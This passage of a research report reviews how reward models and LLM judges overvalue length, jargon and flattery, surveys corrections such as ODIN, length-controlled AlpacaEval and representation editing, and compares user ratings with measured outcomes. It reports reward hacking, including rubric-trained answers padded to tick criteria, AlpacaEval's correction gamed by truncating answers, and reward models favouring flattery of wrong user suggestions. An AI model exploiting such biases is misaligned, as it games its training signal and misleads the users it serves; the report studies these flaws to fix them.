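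A reward model could learn a preference for jargon from its training data even if people don't share that preference. In ordinary training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54% of the time, perhaps because technical words often accompany expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the model's and people's preferences may also differ because editing a single feature makes it more salient to the people judging the pair.

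On flattery, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, reward models slightly less often, and LLM judges 75% to 85% of the time. People probably had no settled preference. The researchers scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote, and the flattery pairs averaged 0.74, while three random votes would average 0.75. No judge could reliably match a majority that unstable. But with 85 usable pairs, the gap between people and the LLM judges is too large to be chance, so these judges consistently favoured the more agreeable version even though people had no common view.

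In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected Arena votes in which people had preferred the shorter, plainer answer, and found that five reward models agreed with only 32.8% of them on average. This is weaker evidence that reward models exaggerate than the edited pairs are, because a model that had learned people's average taste perfectly would also do badly on votes selected for going against that taste.

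### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the excess by training the reward models further on counterfactual pairs. To make each pair, they took a training pair in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. They made 500 to 1,000 pairs for each feature.

The average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the edited version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models disagreed with the majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. When the researchers treated length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' rate of choosing the edited version fell from 48% to 23% for jargon, close to people's 21%, and from 60% to 45% for length, still above people's 34%.

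Agreement on individual pairs clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Both increases could be due to chance, but Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to over-correction, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

This method makes the mistake likely because every new pair puts the feature on the losing answer, which was already the worse one, so the answer with the feature never wins. A developer could also add the feature to some winning answers, and stop training when the model prefers answers with the feature as often as people do. But if people overvalue the feature, a model that matches their rate will overvalue it too.

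### Subtracting a term for length

The simplest correction needs no new pairs. The developer subtracts a penalty from each score:

corrected score = r - αL

where L is the answer's length and α is the charge per unit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a charge of 0.001 per character as one of the methods it tries to beat. At that rate an answer 1,000 characters longer has to score a full point higher just to draw level. A backup guide might earn its first extra 1,000 characters and waste the next, but the charge is the same for both. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) instead estimates the bias from a batch of scored answers, without retraining, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve, because earlier repairs often assumed a straight line.

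The best-known correction of this type was for a test, not a reward model. AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the judge's choices with the equation

logit P = (θ_m - θ_b) + φ·tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψ_m - ψ_b)·γ

The first term compares the strength of model m with that of baseline b, and the last adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. In the middle term, ΔL is the difference in length and σ is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. Setting the middle term to zero after fitting the equation gives the corrected win rate. For example, if the weight φ is 0.8 and two equally good answers differ in length by one standard deviation, the longer one wins 65% of the time before the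 correction and 50% after it.

Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. Afterwards it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Arena's voters may also overvalue length, so agreeing with them more closely does not prove that the ranking measures usefulness better.

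The correction also created a new way to cheat. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, the equation attributed the poor results to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. Like Arena's style control, the method estimates how answers would compare if they were the same length, but users face a different choice when one answer needs the extra space.

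### Separate scores for quality and length

*ODIN* (2024) builds the separation into training. Its reward model produces two scores for each answer, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and their sum has to predict people's choices. Two additional penalties shape the scores. One is

|corr(r_Q, L)| - corr(r_L, L)

which is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. The other pushes the two scores to rely on different internal features. The developer then discards r_L and trains the language model on r_Q alone.

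With ODIN, the correlation between the quality score and answer length fell almost to zero, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared chatbots trained with ODIN to chatbots trained with a length penalty, whose answers were matched for average length, and preferred the ODIN versions. The study used only 60 prompts for each comparison and an early 7-billion-parameter model.

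ODIN's quality score still favoured longer answers more than the raters did. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The score matched their choice in 82.4% of those pairs, but in only 45.4% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer. These figures imply that it picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. ODIN calculates the correlation between score and length over batches that mix answers to different prompts, so a score can be uncorrelated with length across a batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters when a developer picks the best of 16 answers.

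### Editing what the model represents

Newer reward models can have the opposite fault and penalize length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions, where correctness is not a matter of taste. For each question, they had a language model write a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words instead of 171. Padding should not affect how often a reward model scores the correct answer above the wrong one. An older model did so more often when the correct answer was padded. Several leading newer models, whose makers had curated the training data to remove length bias, did so less often.

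Their repair works on h, the list of numbers with which the model represents an answer just before scoring it. They average h over padded answers and over short ones, take the difference as a direction p of length 1, and remove that direction:

h' = h - (p·h)p

This can correct both positive and negative errors. When reward models then chose among 64 answers to new mathematics questions, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

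The same approach reduced the penalty for hedging. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. But the approach did not work for flattery. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model got right without a suggestion from the user, then added a wrong suggestion. The models scored agreement with the wrong suggestion highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

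Liu and colleagues make similar edits for seven features, including formatting and emojis, and choose which to apply to each new dataset. On the Arena votes for plainer answers, the edits raised the reward model's agreement with voters from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still no better than chance. Two methods that retrained the model reached less than 38%. A small model trained with the edited reward wrote answers averaging 285 words, compared with 331 under the original reward, and an LLM judge rated them slightly better. But the method selects features partly by how strongly they affect the scores, so it could also select a feature that people rightly value.

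### Teaching the model what quality is

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that most corrections target a single known bias. It adds that combining several reward models does not eliminate bias, because the models often share the same errors.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct a reward model without listing its biases. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model is then trained to prefer the better version. The method also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Under a question about growing tomatoes, for example, both backup answers are useless, so B should get no credit for its table. This is a good way to make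 c zero, although a model could learn to ignore tables only when the answer is off the subject. The method improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. It assumes that true quality depends only on the qualities the language model lists, so if the list omits ease of reading, the reward model may learn to ignore a real benefit.

Rubrics make the qualities of a good answer explicit by listing them as criteria. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) used rubrics to label pairs of answers and trained a chatbot on the labels. Controlling for length lowered the chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval only slightly, from 42.8% to 42.2%. On another test, controlling for style lowered the score of a chatbot trained with a standard reward model by 4.8 points.

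But rubrics can reward padding in another way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something. After training, answers met 42.5% of the criteria of this kind, up from 27.6%, but did slightly worse on criteria about what to leave out. Listing the facts a backup guide should mention is much easier than listing every way it could confuse a beginner.

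Controlling for length might not help. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a variant whose answers were 42% shorter but no more appropriate to the request, and it describes length as "the vehicle, not the cause" of this decline. Grouping the criteria into broader protocols, instead of adding up separate marks, worked better in both medicine and science.

### Giving less weight to suspicious choices

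Developers can also correct the ratings as the reward model learns from them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have an LLM judge estimate the probability D that bias affected a person's choice. The comparison then gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + exp(-k(θ - D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k sets how steeply the weight falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The weight enters the Bradley-Terry model as a multiplier:

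P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(-w(r_A - r_B)))

When w is close to zero, the formula treats the choice as nearly a coin toss, and the reward model learns little from it. The judge has to assess the choice itself, not just whether the question invites bias, because a rater who resists the bias provides especially useful evidence.

Horter and colleagues simulated the biased choices. They took multiple-choice questions from two datasets about reasoning errors and paired the correct option with the one that a particular bias would favour. They then labelled the biased option the winner three times as often as the correct one. On the larger dataset, a language model trained with the weights chose correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 2% after training with any fixed weight. Results on the smaller dataset were similar, but it had only 21 test questions.

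The method worked well only for biases that the judge could detect. Results improved by more than 80 percentage points over unweighted training for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but barely improved for the four that it detected at close to chance level. If a judge can recognize the biased option with over 85% accuracy, a developer might do as well by training on the judge's choices, which the experiment did not try. An LLM judge that itself favours flattery may fail to flag it.

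The smaller dataset covers eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, but not salience bias as this report defines it. Anchoring and neglect of base rates come closest, since a prominent number or a vivid description can draw attention away from better evidence, but the striking detail is in the problem, not in how the answer is presented. In both datasets the trained model only had to reply A or B, so the results do not show whether weighting would stop a chatbot from adding needless tables.

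Weighting also needs some sound choices. Suppose three raters choose backup answer B for its table and one chooses A. Without weights, the best-fitting lead for A is -1.1. If the judge gives the three choices of B a weight of 0.05 and the choice of A a weight of 0.95, A's lead becomes about 2.5. But if the table sways everyone equally and the judge gives all four choices the same weight w, A's lead is -1.1/w, which is negative for any positive w. Taken literally, a weight of 0.05 extends B's lead to 22, because a weight that low means raters choose almost at random, and only a huge difference in quality could then produce a three-to-one split. If all four raters chose B, no weighting could put A ahead. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 82.7% when half of the labels were correct to 53.5% when one in six was.

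### When the feature helps the user

Any of these repairs can remove real help along with the bias. Suppose a developer reduces the credit for a feature by g, so that the score becomes

r = u + (b - g)·s

If a feature's weight in the reward model is c + b, where c is the credit it deserves and b is bias, reducing the weight by g leaves an error of b - g. This is smaller than the original error only if g is between zero and 2b. Removing all the credit for the feature means setting g to c + b, which leaves an error of -c. That is an improvement only if b is larger than c, meaning that more than half of the feature's weight was bias.

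In the earlier example of tax answers and bedtime stories, removing the whole weight on vividness would reduce the error for tax answers from 0.7 to 0.1 but increase it for stories from 0.1 to 0.7. If the developer estimated the weight from ordinary answers, the correction may also remove d.

To tell whether a correction has gone too far, the developer needs a different kind of rating, held out from both training and fitting the correction. People who have tried to restore a folder could rate the backup answers, and experts who have checked the total could rate the tax answers. More ratings of the original kind cannot show whether ODIN's accuracy fell by 0.9 points because it lost useful information or because it stopped copying the raters' bias.

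The developer should then look separately at pairs where the better answer has the feature and pairs where the worse one does. Suppose that people who restored their files preferred the answer with a table in 240 of 400 pairs and the plain answer in 160. These results are invented:

| | Table better (240 pairs) | Plain better (160 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 90% correct | 40% correct | 70% |
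| Partial correction | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Full correction | 60% | 75% | 66% |

A developer who tested only the pairs where the plain answer was better would choose the full correction, even though it is the worst of the three overall. With 400 pairs, the partial correction's two-point gain could be due to chance, so a real test would need more pairs.

The same ratings can help set the size of the correction. The developer fits

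logit P = a[(r_A - r_B) - g(s_A - s_B)]

where P is the chance that people prefer A after trying the answers, and a allows for the two kinds of rating being on different scales. Because these people have experienced whatever help the table gave, the best-fitting g estimates b alone, unlike a regression on the original ratings. The estimate will be off if the reward model misses much of the substance, or if people still give the table undeserved credit after using it. The developer should fit g separately for stories and tax, and test it on pairs that were not part of the fit.

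## Checking ratings against what people achieve with the AI

A rating of backup advice is an opinion, even when it comes from someone who followed the advice and then tried to restore a folder. A few studies also measured what people achieved with an AI's help and compared it with their opinion of that help. The two often differ, but that isn't enough to show salience bias, because people may also misjudge an AI that saves them effort, is new to them, or makes errors they can't see.

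### A useful model that programmers disliked

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others each had one of seven language models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Software recorded the time per task and how often programmers accepted a suggestion or copied code from a chat reply. Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

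| | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | -64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | -78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

The larger CodeLlama model saved about a minute per task, although that saving could be due to chance. Programmers who used its chat version were 23% faster than those who used the smaller model's chat version, a statistically significant difference. But programmers accepted the larger model's suggestions only a third as often as GPT-3.5's, even though the two models saved similar amounts of time.

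We can't conclude that programmers preferred the smaller, worse CodeLlama model, because the gap between the 5% and 9% acceptance rates could be due to chance. Acceptance rate is also a crude measure of preference, since a trivial suggestion counts the same as one that saves ten minutes. Code that programmers accepted from the larger model stayed in their programs longer than code they accepted from the smaller one.

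Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the larger model. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others, and six people complained about the delay. Mozannar and colleagues found no significant effect of the delay on performance. This resembles salience bias, because users notice every wait but can't see the time a better answer saves. But the irritation came from the software rather than from anything striking in the answers. With autocomplete, the main complaint was that suggestions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language, which is a good reason to reject them.

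### Developers who felt faster than they were

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with more experienced programmers, run in early 2025 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

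For example, a task might take 119 minutes with AI and 100 without it. A developer who believed that AI had saved 20% of the time would think the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. The developers could generally judge time reasonably well. They recorded how long each task took, and their predictions of task length correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

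The simplest explanation for the mistake is that developers expected AI to help and then saw nothing that clearly contradicted them. They had been about as optimistic before they started, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger time savings, of 39% and 38%. Salience may also have contributed, because a page of code that appears in seconds could make a stronger impression than scattered minutes of waiting and correcting. In the screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

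They may also have mistaken ease for speed, though a later workplace survey gives this explanation little support. Some said that working with AI took less effort, others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using the AI code editor Cursor after the trial. But in the later survey, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), the hours people said AI had saved them correlated at only 0.11 with their ratings of its effect on mental load. If people judged speed mainly by ease, the correlation should be stronger.

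People can also underestimate AI's help. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster, but according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), they estimated their gain at only about 35%. This result doesn't fit the idea that salience bias always makes people overrate impressive tools.

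The slowdown found in 2025 no longer applies to current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, that covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers from the original trial and 4% for new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably underestimates of the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

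Later estimates are much higher. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI tripled their speed, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation starts from an eightfold increase in code and assumes that the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

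Current AI very probably speeds up many developers, but nobody has a reliable measurement to compare with their estimates, so we don't know whether they still exaggerate the gain. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (November 2026), a review, found that studies of perceived productivity gave more positive results than studies using objective measures, but cautions that the two may not measure the same thing. A developer who uses AI to attempt work they would otherwise have skipped may gain a lot without finishing any one task sooner.

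### Judging a plan before carrying it out

Researchers face a similar problem when they judge an idea before testing it. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for studies of language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had produced the other 19. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics and spent about 100 hours on experiments and a short paper. Expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects out of 10. Si and colleagues compared these scores with reviewers' earlier scores for the proposals.

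| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas ended up scoring higher, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

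Unseen flaws explain the drop better than salience does. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished papers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six of the AI proposals did include an eye-catching promise to have people evaluate the results, and one reviewer was excited by a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages. The researchers replaced these evaluations with automatic ones to save time and money. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

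The scores after execution are also ratings, although reviewers had much better evidence for them. People working on AI ideas also spent less time executing them, 94 hours compared with 113, which may have hurt their results. But reviewers judged the two groups' code equally good and their work equally faithful to the original ideas.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measured success more directly. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. The 126 participants chose the plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to answer the question. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for only 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

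These figures probably understate how well people chose. Participants made 4,388 attempts with 600 plans, or about seven per plan. Suppose one plan leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and the other 60%. Seven attempts with each would identify the better plan only about 79% of the time, so even a perfect judge would seem to make many mistakes. Balepur and colleagues have stronger evidence that doesn't depend on labeling one plan as better. People were about as fast and accurate with the plan they rejected as with the one they chose.

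Surface features predicted people's choices better than they predicted success. Participants preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps, the opposite of the preference for length in many chatbot ratings. Those features had no clear relationship with success in mathematics, but shorter plans did help in trivia, so some of the preference for brevity was justified.

One question was about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works. One plan for answering it was to find his "major films", and the other was to find his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the plan with the livelier phrase, but five people typed that phrase into the search tool and landed on the wrong page. Everyone with the plainer plan answered correctly, compared with 67% of those with the livelier one. Salience may explain the preference, but people could not easily have foreseen how the search tool would respond.

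Similar gaps appear in teaching and everyday tasks. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) found that students choosing between two memory aids picked the more effective one only 51% of the time. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined about 5,000 rated conversations in which an assistant guided people through recipes and DIY jobs. Ratings correlated only weakly (0.26) with how far people got in the task. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since a cook who only wanted the ingredients could leave early and satisfied. Three outsiders who rated the transcripts agreed well with one another (a correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users (0.24), so a developer can't assume that paid raters can tell how helpful users found the AI.

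### Feature fatigue

Shoppers can also choose a product that they later find frustrating. A 2005 paper by Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust, summarized in AcaWiki's *Feature Fatigue*, described how people want many features when they are shopping, and add more when they can customize a product, but the complexity overwhelms them once they start using it. After using a product, they care more about ease of use than the number of features, according to a later article by the researchers, excerpted in Experientia's *Defeating feature fatigue*.

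Salience is a plausible cause, because a shop can list features on a box more easily than it can show how annoying the menus will be. But shoppers may also overestimate their patience, or reasonably pay for a feature they might need one day. Similarly, the table of storage services in backup answer B may look thorough to a rater but leave a user unable to choose one. The researchers advised companies to have people use real products or prototypes in market research.

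### An experiment on presentation alone

None of these studies changed how striking the help was while keeping its substance the same. The edited-pair experiments described earlier came closer, but they didn't measure whether people succeeved when they followed the advice. A better test would vary only how striking the help is and also measure those outcomes.

The researchers would start with perhaps 100 practical questions with results that can be checked, such as how to back up photos or work out a tax bill. For each question, they would write a plain answer and a striking one with the same facts and steps. An expert would confirm that both were correct, and a separate group would confirm that the striking version drew more attention. Because neither version would contain an error, the test would avoid the main problem with the shopping study, in which people rated a misleading chatbot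 well.

Users would receive one version at random and rate it before starting the task. They would follow the advice while software recorded whether they succeeded and how long they took. A week later, the researchers would show them the answer again, tell them how the task had turned out and ask for a second rating. Other people, who did not do the task, would see both versions and vote for one.

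For some tasks, researchers can't wait for real consequences or risk causing them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a study that avoided both by using written medical cases. Participants read a case, used a language model, and decided whether to stay at home, call an ambulance or do something in between. The researchers compared each decision with the answer that three physicians had agreed on.

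The experiment could also test other explanations for a gap between ratings and results. Users could report how much effort the task took, in case the striking version made it easier without making it faster or more successful. To test whether novelty raises ratings, the researchers could give some users several striking answers over a few weeks and see whether their ratings fell.

Votes and success rates are on different scales. To compare them, the researchers could add a third version of the answer that leaves out a useful step, such as testing the backup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full answer wins 60% of votes against this version and raises task success from 50% to 65%. The log odds of a 60% vote are 0.41, so each percentage point of success corresponds to about 0.027 in log odds. If the striking answer wins 55% of votes against the plain one, its log odds are 0.20, which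 means voters valued its presentation as highly as about seven points of success. If the presentation actually adds two points, the other five reflect either bias or the pleasure of reading it. Ratings from people who know the outcome would help to distinguish these. The conversion could differ for other kinds of flaw, so the researchers should test several.

### How many people the experiment needs

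To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)]/(p₁ - p₂)²

people. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting 65% success against 60% takes about 1,470 people per group, or 2,940 in all. For votes, the formula is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/(p - 0.5)², so detecting a 55% preference takes only about 780 votes.

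The number of people needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting 62% success against 60% would take about 9,300 people per group. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* needed only 68 students to show a clear benefit, because those with a language model made the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Two versions of the same correct answer are unlikely to produce such different success rates.

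Suppose a vote takes two minutes, a task and its two ratings take 40 minutes, and participants earn $15 an hour. The votes would cost about $390 and the tasks about $29,400, or 75 times as much. If a fifth of users dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,700 to end up with 2,940. Real costs vary widely with the task. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on their study of three-minute questions. At the rates they paid, Si and colleagues would have spent about $120,000 on researchers and reviewers, not including computing.

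Giving each person several tasks would reduce the number of tasks and people needed. If everyone did six tasks, three with each version, the researchers could compare the same person's results across the two versions. Suppose a fifth of the variation in success comes from differences between people. The test would then need about 1,180 tasks per version instead of 1,470, and about 390 people could complete the tasks for both versions. But people may notice the two styles and guess the purpose. They may also improve with practice, so the order of the versions should be random.

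Even the full experiment could miss a small benefit. If 60% of people succeeded in both groups of 1,470, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from -3.5 to +3.5 percentage points. A developer could rule out a five-point benefit from the striking version, but a two-point benefit would still be possible and might justify some of the extra votes.
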